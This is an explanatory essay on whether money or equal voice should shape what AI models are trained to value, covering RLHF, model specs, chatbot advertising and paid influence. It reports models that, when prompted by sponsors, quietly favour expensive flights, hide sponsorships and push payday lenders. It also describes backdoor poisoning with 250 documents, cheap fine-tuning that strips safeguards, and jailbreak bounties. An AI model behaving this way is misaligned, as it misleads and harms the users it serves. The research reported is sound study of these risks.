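# Money or Equal Voice: Who Should Influence What AI Systems Are Trained to Value?

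## What does it mean to weight influence by money or by persons?

An AI model's default is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said what it should do. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually doesn't specify how long the answer should be, what tone it should take, or whether it should suggest seeing a doctor. Developers settle these matters in training, using the preferences of their own staff, workers hired to judge answers, customers, or survey respondents.

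Weighting influence over defaults by money gives a party more say the more it pays or could pay, while weighting it by persons gives everyone the same say, whatever they pay. Neither describes current practice very well. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for collective control of AI, observes that a small number of decision-makers still make many of the consequential choices centrally. How training works determines where money or votes could enter.

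### How training produces a default

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists publicly available internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that AI models write). The model picks up the opinions and manners of the people who wrote the text, but they weren't writing to influence a chatbot. The deliberate preferences at this stage come from the people who select the data, typically a small group deciding alone, as Bachmann and colleagues note.

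A model that has had only pretraining may produce repetitive or harmful text, so developers also collect judgments of its outputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes the standard procedure. An annotator, who is usually paid, sees a prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. Each recorded judgment is a preference label. Some projects ask for rankings or scores instead. Earlier projects found annotators through the marketplaces and contractors Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge. A label reflects both the annotator's own taste and the criteria the developer hands out, such as "helpful" or "unbiased".

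Labels can cover only a sliver of what a model might write. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes an output and returns a number. In the usual version, the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and if one leads by a point, its chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' labels as closely as possible. This step adds no new human preferences, but it combines the existing ones into one score per output. The method therefore treats annotators as noisy observers of a single true standard. Conitzer and colleagues object that when annotators really disagree, pooling their labels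 amounts to an opaque or flawed way of aggregating preferences.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the main model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards outputs that score highly. The whole process, from labelling through this step, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The last step can run without annotators, though engineers still choose the algorithm, how closely to keep the model to its earlier behaviour, and whether to collect new labels during training. One popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the main model directly on the labels without a reward model, so the human input still comes from the labels.

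People need not supply all the labels either. Under constitutional AI, which Anthropic began using to train Claude in 2023, humans write principles and a model applies them, so human preferences enter through the wording of the principles. In the critique phase, the model answers a prompt, revises its answer to fit one of the principles, and repeats this with other principles. The final revision becomes a training example. In the labelling phase, a feedback model reads a prompt, some principles and two answers, and assigns a probability to each answer. These probabilities go into the reward model's training data in place of a human label.

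So it matters who chooses the wording. Anthropic's 2023 list drew on sources like the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long explanatory text. The new text is a model specification, which is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on the draft, and Claude now uses the text to write training conversations and rank possible responses. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dozens of people have contributed text to the equivalent document, the Model Spec. Anyone in the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI also credits public feedback for many revisions. Developers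 in several countries now publish such documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one, as they report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

A model's trained default can also differ from the written one. OpenAI gives four reasons for gaps between its Spec and its production models: training lags behind the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, no training set covers every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that make it behave differently later. Anyone who wants to change a default could therefore try to change the document or the training data, but at these companies outsiders can inspect only the document. Training data can also shape a default quite indirectly. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, researchers trained models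 on AI-written documents, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is, before a smaller round of training on chat transcripts.

### Hard rules and defaults

OpenAI's March 2026 account divides the contents of the Model Spec by who can override them. Hard rules bind every user and every business that builds on the model, and only OpenAI can change them. Most of them prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the ranking of instructions. For example, the model must not help a user make a bomb.

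Defaults are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and OpenAI sorts them by how easily they can be overridden. A hint in the conversation can change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can change truthfulness and objectivity, so that a user who gets a different factual stance has visibly asked for it. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a low-ranking default against abuse. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write it, and counts it as a violation if the reply dwells on the ethics of the business first. Many people would presumably prefer a reply that did so, which makes this a fair example of the choices at issue.

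The division remained when OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. However, one section, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, had changed from a hard rule to a default that users can override. The practical effect may be small, but the change shows that OpenAI also decides which sections are rules and which are defaults.

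Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), businesses can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits the business sets. For example, an airline can tell Claude not to discuss the weather with customers. A business can also stop its users from changing certain things, such as the language Claude replies in.

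Defaults matter even when so much is adjustable, partly because people can override only what they notice and know how to change. OpenAI chose defaults so that nobody has to write instructions before every conversation, which means it expects them to stand most of the time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) refers to hundreds of millions of users, so even if nine in ten of them changed a particular default, tens of millions would still have it. And when a model works as an agent on a task with many steps, its instructions rarely cover every detail. For example, someone who tells an agent to book a hotel may never see the hotels it passed over.

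Defaults may also affect what people think. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, collect evidence that models influence their users. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about the other person, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time. The co-writing result is more relevant here, because a developer could build a slant into a writing assistant without any user requesting it. Salvi and colleagues measured how well a model persuades when persuasion is its task.

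Some defaults set users' interests against each other, because people with opposed interests can send the same message. Askell and colleagues consider a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and potential overdoses, with no instructions from a business. Refusing would fail real nurses, while answering could harm a person at risk who has lied about the job. They favour answering, with care, unless the context makes the claim implausible. Since either choice benefits some people and harms others, choosing a default implies a view about how to add up gains and losses across people.

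### The choice as a weighted sum

Welfare economics has a compact notation for such choices. Among the available defaults, pick the one, d, that makes this sum as large as possible:

W(d) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(d)

Here uᵢ(d) is what person i gains from default d (a loss counts as negative), and wᵢ is that person's welfare weight, the number we multiply the gain by before adding it to the total. Influence is weighted by persons if the weights are equal and by money if they rise with payment.

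Suppose a developer is considering switching a model from short answers to step-by-step ones, and only three people use it. The figures are invented.

| Person | Gain from the switch | Monthly payment | Gain × equal weight of 1 | Gain × payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +4 | $5 | +4 | +20 |
| Ben | −1 | $20 | −1 | −20 |
| Chloe | −2 | $20 | −2 | −40 |
| Sum | | | +1 | −40 |

With equal weights the switch goes ahead. With weights proportional to payment it does not, although nobody's gain or loss has changed.

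A vote would also have blocked the switch, by two to one. Equal votes are therefore not the same as equal weights, even though both treat persons equally. A vote is ordinal feedback, which records only which option each person prefers. The sum needs cardinal feedback, which also records by how much they prefer it. It also needs Ada's 4 and Ben's 1 to be on a common scale, which is hard for any survey to ensure.

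Nor do equal ballots settle the outcome without a counting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C:

- 4 voters rank them A, B, C
- 4 voters rank them A, C, B
- 9 voters rank them B, C, A
- 4 voters rank them C, A, B
- 2 voters rank them C, B, A

Three procedures that count every ballot equally each pick a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the method breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest victory, A over B, and B wins.

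The table weighted influence by actual payments. An economist might instead add up everyone's willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get one outcome rather than another. This total has no explicit weights, but it still tends to give more weight to richer people's gains, because willingness to pay depends partly on income.

The sum also leaves open whom to include. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system affects, and add that small children and animals might need representatives. In practice, a person who pays nothing, labels nothing and answers no survey has a weight close to zero, unless someone at the company considers their interests. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development, but they want a democratic process to set those weights, such as a deliberative council with expert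 advisers, so that technical arguments cannot simply override what people want. Choosing the weights democratically already favours persons over money, and a defender of markets need not accept it.

The gains and losses are also hard to measure. If Ben can get his short answers back by typing one sentence, he loses only the trouble of typing it, and his −1 should be closer to zero. The gains and losses that remain fall mostly on people who do not know that they can change the setting, or whose provider has locked it. Preferences can also drift towards what the model already does. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, a personal assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate at every step, in proportion to the distance between them. When the estimate is slow to update, people can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances.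 This result comes from a simulation, not from real users, but it suggests some caution about surveys that ask people whether they like a default they have lived with for years.

### Three relations to money

Money and AI training meet in several ways, and only some of them are money-weighted influence.

The clearest case of weighting influence by money is paying a developer to change what a model tells other people. A hotel chain, for example, might pay to have its hotels named first when anyone asks where to stay in Lisbon. OpenAI has published a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Like the rest of the Spec, this is a statement of intent, and the model's training may not match it.

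Labellers receive money instead of spending it. A student earns an hourly wage for comparing pairs of answers. Her judgments enter the reward model, so she has some influence, but she applies criteria that somebody else wrote, and a higher wage would not make her labels count for more. If the hotel chain paid her wages and told her to favour its hotels, the influence would be the chain's, and her labels would be sponsored feedback.

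Most paying customers buy a model's services. Suppose a bakery uses a model to answer its customers' emails. OpenAI charges $1 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $5 per million output tokens for its GPT-6.1 Terra model, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so a month with two million tokens in and one million out would cost the bakery $7. For that, the bakery gets replies and the right to adjust the model's defaults in its own application, but not in anyone else's. Customers as a group may have more influence, since a developer wants to keep them. Askell and colleagues concede that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude.

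Buying a service can be hard to distinguish from buying a default. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's chat replies more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on its Free and Go plans. According to Releasebot, the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. From that day, the default amount of flattery depended on the user's plan, although OpenAI, not its subscribers, had set both levels.

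## Can advertisers and sponsors buy what a model says?

A hotel chain that wants more guests in Lisbon could spend money on chatbots in three ways. It could buy an advertisement that appears next to a chatbot's answer. It could pay the company running the chatbot to add an instruction, such as "mention these hotels first", which the model reads before it answers. Or it could pay for training data, such as preference labels that favour its hotels, so that the model recommends them without such an instruction.

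Of advertisements, instructions and training data, only training data changes what the model is trained to value. An advertisement is not supposed to change the model's answer, and an instruction stops working once somebody deletes it.

### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", which means that ads do not influence answers. It also promises that every ad is labeled and kept separate from the answer. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads, so someone looking up recipes may see an ad for meal kits. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. During the test, OpenAI also kept ads away from topics like health and politics.

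ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's software seems to fit the promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that picks ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, so a reply still arrives if the ad system fails. The ad system has its own language model, with extra training, that reads the conversation and nominates ads. Advertising therefore already shapes the training of one OpenAI model, though not of the one that answers the user.

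An outside audit supports the visible part of the promise. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, roughly one for every 35, and found them clearly separated from the text of the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This is good evidence about the layout but much weaker evidence about the wording of the answers. To check the wording, outsiders would have to compare ChatGPT with a version that OpenAI had trained without any advertisers in mind, and they have no such version.

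The audit's main finding was that lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2 percent for every extra $1,000 of median household income in the account's neighbourhood. If that rate holds across the range, a $20,000 difference in income corresponds to odds about a third lower. Race had no statistically significant effect, although the researchers thought their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not say why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain groups, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. Three of the four researchers returned to the subject for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

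The gap is probably wider across all users, because richer people can more easily afford the Plus and Pro plans, which have no ads. Users on the Free plan can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that ads let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying, and that access to AI will help determine whether it widens opportunity or reinforces existing divides. Only 3 percent of American households buy AI for personal use, according to Bisaha's *A handful of American households pay for AI* (2026). Ads seem unlikely to change that much, because Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that only 6 percent will switch to a paid plan and that heavy users will stay.

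The sums are still modest, however. At the end of August 2026, the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That comes to less than a dollar per user per year, while the Go plan costs $96 a year in the United States. The figure should rise, since many countries had no ads yet. For now, ads look more like a supplement to OpenAI's other income than what keeps ChatGPT free.

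Anthropic made the opposite choice in February 2026. *Claude is a space to think* pledges that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and that Claude will not insert product placements users didn't ask for. Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The example is a stronger argument against ads inside answers than against OpenAI's current system, which avoids health topics and so might well show no ad in a conversation about sleep.

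Anthropic argues that even separate ads give a developer a reason to optimise for how long people use the product and how often they return, because the ads earn more when both increase. But the most useful conversation may be a short one. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model, one of which ends every answer with a question, and keeps that version because people stay longer. Advertising revenue has then indirectly affected how the model is trained, even though no advertiser asked for the change.

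Subscriptions create some of the same pressure, because a company wants its subscribers to renew. But an extra message can earn the company money if it sells advertising, while under a flat monthly fee it only adds to the company's costs.

OpenAI's advertising principles say that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Its Model Spec also commits to not optimising responses for revenue or "non-beneficial" time on the site, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. It is reasonable to ask how long the company will keep to that distinction as its ad revenue grows. dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, expects it not to hold, because advertisers are a second group of customers with more money than users, and developers will end up shaping users to suit them. This prediction goes further than the evidence so far. OpenAI says its subscription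 and business sales are strong, which gives it a reason to keep its paying users happy too.

Both companies could change their policies. OpenAI says that the independence of answers "will always remain true", but it also plans new ad formats and new ways of buying ads, and it introduced a visual format in October. Anthropic says only that it would be open about its reasons if it had to revisit its pledge. Forrester expects Anthropic to introduce ads eventually because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his mind about them. One reversal at a different company is weak evidence for that forecast, although Anthropic has left the possibility open.

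### Instructions to favour a sponsor

A business that runs a chatbot can give the model a system message, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A travel site that builds its chatbot on an OpenAI model has made no such promise, and it may earn commissions from only some airlines.

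Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models from seven families (Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama) behave in that position. They drew up seven situations in which the user's interest conflicts with the company's, based on American advertising law and the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. In most of the tests, the model worked for a flight-booking company whose system message contained a suggestion, rather than an order, to prioritise certain airlines. This left the model some freedom to put the customer first. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's bias for or against a brand would not affect the results.

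| Situation | Choice that favours the sponsor | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|
| Two flights are available, and the sponsored one costs almost twice as much | Recommending the sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| The user asks to book with an airline that is not a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsored flight anyway | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
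| The model describes both flights | Describing the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast about 95%, Qwen 3 Next 66%, Claude 4.5 Opus about 0% |
| The model brings up a sponsored flight | Not mentioning the sponsorship | 65% on average, GPT-5.1 89%, Claude 4.5 Opus 98% |
| The sponsored flight is more expensive | Not mentioning the price | 21% on average, GPT-3.5 92% |
| The user asks for help with a maths problem | Also recommending a sponsored study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
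| A user in financial trouble asks for advice | Recommending a sponsored payday lender | Over 60% for every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus, at 0 to 1% |

In the first situation, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The payday loan result is perhaps the most worrying, because the system message in that test instructed the model to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. But Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in the booking test. The models favoured sponsors by what they emphasised and left out, which a customer would find harder to notice than a lie.

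No model did best on every test. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lenders, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. On two tests GPT-5.1 did the opposite of Claude, ignoring the study service and often recommending the lenders. A company would have to test its own chatbot to know how it treats customers.

The models also treated customers differently according to their apparent wealth, which was suggested by details such as their jobs. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 62 percentage points. This could be seen as consideration for poorer customers or as charging people what they can afford. In the booking test, however, some models promoted sponsored flights more often to poorer customers.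 Llama 4 Maverick, with reasoning, interrupted 53 percent of poorer customers with a sponsored flight and 31 percent of richer ones.

To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1 and 20 percent and the customer's wealth between $400 and $200,000. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(recommends the sponsored flight) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂

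Here c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. β measures how much the model responds to the customer's loss and γ how much it responds to the company's gain, so the two work rather like welfare weights. α measures the model's tendency to favour the sponsored flight regardless of either. Because the customer's loss is divided by wealth, an extra $200 counts as 0.5 for someone with $400 and 0.001 for someone with $200,000.

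Most models had a moderate to strong pull towards the sponsored flight. Most also responded to the customer's loss, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. So in this experiment a sponsor got a good deal of influence simply by being named in the instruction, and did not reliably get more by paying more. That is a strange kind of money-weighted influence, closer to an entry fee than to an auction. Wu and colleagues add the caveat that some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. (Researchers have also proposed real auctions over the content of answers, as in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026).)

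When the system message told models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did so more than 90 percent of the time. Models also recommended the expensive ticket 21 percent of the time on average when customers could afford only the cheaper one.

All of this concerns instructions. Nobody in the study paid for training, and no model was changed. Wu and colleagues say a company could also favour sponsors through reward modelling, which they did not test. Their experiment measures how far a model goes along with a sponsor when the instruction leaves it a choice, a default that training had already produced. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast got the same suggestion and behaved very differently, so developers evidently have some control over this default, whether or not they set it deliberately. The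 newest models in the study date from late 2025, and their successors may behave better or worse.

The results also bear on OpenAI's argument about access. Wu and colleagues point out that a free chatbot with ads may be worth much less to its users than the same chatbot without ads. That would be true of a chatbot that behaved like the ones they tested, but it is less clearly true of ChatGPT as long as OpenAI keeps ads out of the answers.

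### Paying for training data

When a sponsor pays for training data, its preference becomes part of the model. The preference is more durable than an instruction, applies in every relevant conversation, and doesn't appear in any system message. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the worry that without access to ChatGPT's training data, users cannot check whether OpenAI has nudged the answers towards one product. The same would be true of any model whose developer keeps its training data private, even if the developer sells no ads.

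Selling influence over what a model says is technically feasible. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a model called Phi-4-Ads, which was trained on a dataset of advertising to work ads into its replies. The researchers chose this goal themselves, and no sponsor was involved. In a related test, instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2 percent. A developer or customer who looked only at such scores could easily miss a commercial slant.

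No major developer is publicly known to have sold a sponsor a place in its training data. In the documented attempts to influence models, people have instead published text on the web, where developers may collect it for pretraining and chatbots may find it when they search.

Israel's government has paid for an attempt to influence how chatbots portray it. In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, registered as a foreign agent for Israel under a $6 million contract. The contract covered social media content and websites meant to influence chatbots' answers, which it called "GPT framing". Its main stated goal was 50 million impressions a month among human audiences, and no published measurement seems to show whether any model's answers changed.

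The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles in 2024, far more than its small readership could explain, and some researchers concluded that the intended audience was AI models. It is not publicly known who pays for the network. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of around 5 percent. In that study, the chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites on obscure questions that few reliable sources had covered.

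The gap is probably due largely to the choice of questions, since NewsGuard built its test around the network's own claims. Neither study shows that the articles changed any model's training. A chatbot with web search can repeat an article it has just found, and it will stop if its developer blocks the site. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to test models with web search off and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the articles.

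Compassion in Machine Learning, a nonprofit advocacy group, writes synthetic documents intended to make models take animal suffering more seriously. The group chose the target, and its funders paid for the work. In its own tests on a small open model, training on a few thousand documents raised the model's score on a benchmark of concern for animals, but the advantage faded after further training on unrelated material. Developers train their models a great deal after pretraining, so a sponsor hoping to buy a default this way would need the documents' effect to last through all of that training.

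Narrow effects may be easier to buy than broad ones. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents planted in training data were enough to make models of various sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Writing 250 documents costs very little. But a general preference for one hotel chain or one government is a much broader effect, and the experiment did not test how many documents that would take.

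If sponsors could reliably change what models say by publishing text, influence would go to whoever could afford to publish the most, even if no developer chose to sell it. Developers can filter their training data, and they have a commercial incentive to do so because they earn nothing from text that others plant.

### Bounties

A bounty is a reward for finding a specified kind of fault. Unlike sponsored feedback, it buys the payer information about a model, and the developer still decides what to do with that information.

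In an early example from 2021, Twitter offered prizes of up to $3,500 for demonstrating harms in the algorithm that cropped photos in its feed. Twitter supplied the scoring rules, but the entrants chose which harms to look for. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated many variants of the same faces and showed that the algorithm favoured ones that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The algorithm was not a language model, and his entry measured its bias, not any improvement to it. Twitter had already started to move away from automatic cropping before the contest.

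Anthropic's bounties for safety faults gave entrants less choice. In a test it described in early 2025, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting a protected version of Claude to answer ten forbidden questions, which the company had written. None of the 183 participants succeeded, despite an estimated 3,000 hours of trying. In a public challenge that followed, four people got through every level, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic learned how well its safeguards held up and found specific weaknesses to fix, but participants had no say over which questions Claude should refuse.

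In both cases the company being tested paid for the test. Someone is therefore likely to act on the findings, but faults the company would prefer not to hear about may never get a bounty. Outside groups could fund their own bounties, perhaps with matching funds from a foundation, and choose the targets themselves. For example, a group worried about how chatbots treat indebted users could pay for conversations in which a chatbot recommends a payday lender. It would still need the developer's cooperation to turn those conversations into training data.

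## How do paying customers shape a model's defaults?

Developers sell access to their models, whether or not they also carry advertising, and the people and businesses who buy it have views about how the models should behave.

Customers can act on their views in four ways. They can adjust their own version of a model, which doesn't change anyone else's. Their spending can change the default for everyone by giving developers a reason to train some skills before others, and their conversations can also change it if they become training data. Finally, customers can complain or threaten to leave. This has mostly changed which models people can use and on what terms, although in at least one case it seems to have affected training too.

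### Adjusting one customer's version

A business can change a model's default most easily by writing an instruction, as long as the instruction stays within the developer's hard limits. For example, a bakery that uses a model to answer email can tell it to sign every message with the shop's name. OpenAI also has usage policies, separate from the Model Spec, on what people may do with its products, so a customer could get a model to do something that breaks OpenAI's terms.

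Customer fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The bakery would collect a few hundred old emails with the best replies its staff wrote, and the developer would train a copy of the model on them until it wrote similar replies. The bakery would then test the copy, add examples where it did badly, and use it in place of the ordinary model. Nobody would have to restate the new habits in a system message, but they would still affect only the people who write to the bakery.

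A developer's limits are harder to maintain under fine-tuning than under instructions, because fine-tuning lets the customer change the model that is supposed to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the resulting model complied with nearly any harmful request. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore has to check its customers' training data as well as their prompts.

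OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its published timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create new ones from July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI shuts down the base model, which for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 happens on January 14, 2027. In some cases, customers can arrange dedicated capacity through the sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

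OpenAI once compared fine-tuning to having a suit tailored. It now says that its newest models reduce the need for it, according to Tessl, a software company. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) argues instead that few companies customised models because no service made it cheap and reliable enough. The lab has an interest in saying so, since it sells Tinker, a fine-tuning service. Tinker's customers supply the examples and write the code that determines which outputs earn a reward, which gives them far more control over a model than instructions do.

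If OpenAI's business customers mostly stay, they will have to rely more on instructions, which rarely cover everything. So the end of fine-tuning probably makes OpenAI's own choices matter more to them.

### What revenue encourages developers to train

Anthropic says it earns money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions and reinvests it in improving Claude. Neither Anthropic nor any other major developer publishes how it decides which improvements come first, but revenue probably has some effect. A company whose largest customers are software firms has good reason to spend its next month of training on code rather than poetry, and the model then becomes better at code for everyone who uses it.

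Paying customers can shape a model's defaults without OpenAI breaking its commitment not to optimise responses for revenue. A developer can train a model to give each user the most useful answer it can, and still choose which kinds of usefulness to work on based on what sells.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, offer a mathematical model of how such money affects a general-purpose system. It has two players, a developer and a specialist, which might be a company that turns the developer's model into a product for lawyers. They start by agreeing on δ, the share of the product's revenue that goes to the developer. The developer then builds the general model up to a performance level α₀, and the specialist improves it to α₁ for its own field. Each pays for its own work. If revenue equals final performance and costs rise with the square of the improvement, the profits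 are:

Developer: δα₁ − c₀α₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for the developer and the specialist, respectively. The specialist moves last, so we solve for its choice first. It keeps improving the product until one more unit of performance would cost as much as the specialist's share of the extra revenue, so it adds (1 − δ)/2c₁. The same reasoning gives the developer's choice, α₀ = δ/2c₀. As the developer's share δ rises, the developer improves the general model more and the specialist adds less.

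Laufer and colleagues illustrate the game with an 80/20 split. The developer reaches a performance of 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and they divide revenue of 25 into 20 and 5. These are the levels the companies would choose if c₀ were about 0.019 and c₁ were 0.025. Other splits at the same costs work out as follows:

| Developer's share | General model | After fine-tuning | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
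|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 25 | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| 53% | 14 | 23.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 19% | 5 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 10.6 |

A specialist that could dictate the terms would pick the 19 percent row. If it kept all the revenue instead, the developer would build nothing, and the specialist would have to do all the work itself for a profit of 10. One of the main results of *Fine-Tuning Games* is that even a company with all the bargaining power may do better by sharing revenue, because the other company then invests.

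The 53 percent row is what Laufer and colleagues call the egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller of the two profits as large as possible. They also consider splits that maximise the sum or the product of the profits. All of these are ways of being fair to two companies, and neither formula has a term for people who use the product or are affected by it without using it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a measure of social welfare would also have to include consumers and outside stakeholders.

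With many specialists, the developer collects a share from each, and how good it makes the general model depends on the total. Suppose a unit of performance earns ten times as much in law as in schools, and the developer takes the same share of both. Law then has ten times as much influence as schools on how good the general model becomes, so influence is weighted by money even though no law firm has asked for anything.

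The model also predicts which fields will adapt the technology. A specialist's choice depends on whether its share of the revenue would cover its costs if it used the general model as it is, and whether a little more work would bring in more than it costs. If both are true, the specialist is a "contributor" and improves the general model for its field. If only the first is true, it is a "free-rider" and sells the general model unchanged. If neither is true, it is an "abstainer" and stays out. A specialist that can't cover its costs at first but would gain from a little more work may contribute or abstain. Free-riders depend most on the developer's defaults because they pass them on to their customers. Abstainers bring in no revenue, so the developer has no financial reason to consider their fields.

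*Fine-Tuning Games* treats performance as a single number, and raising it helps every field, so schools benefit from the lawyers' money. But customers want different things from many defaults, and the paper's model does not cover a developer that has to choose between two directions. Its logic still extends fairly naturally to such choices about values. Suppose one change would earn law firms an extra $10 million, another would earn schools an extra $4 million, and the developer takes half of each. The developer would make $5 million from the first and $2 million from the second, so if both cost the same, it will make the change that law firms want. It will not consider whether schools would benefit more in some way that they can't pay for.

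Real developers mostly charge by the token or by the month, so δ only roughly represents the share of its earnings that a customer pays. The work by Laufer and colleagues is entirely theoretical, so the prediction about direction still needs evidence. A good test would compare changes in a developer's training priorities with changes in its sources of revenue, but outsiders can see neither in much detail.

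### Whose conversations become training data

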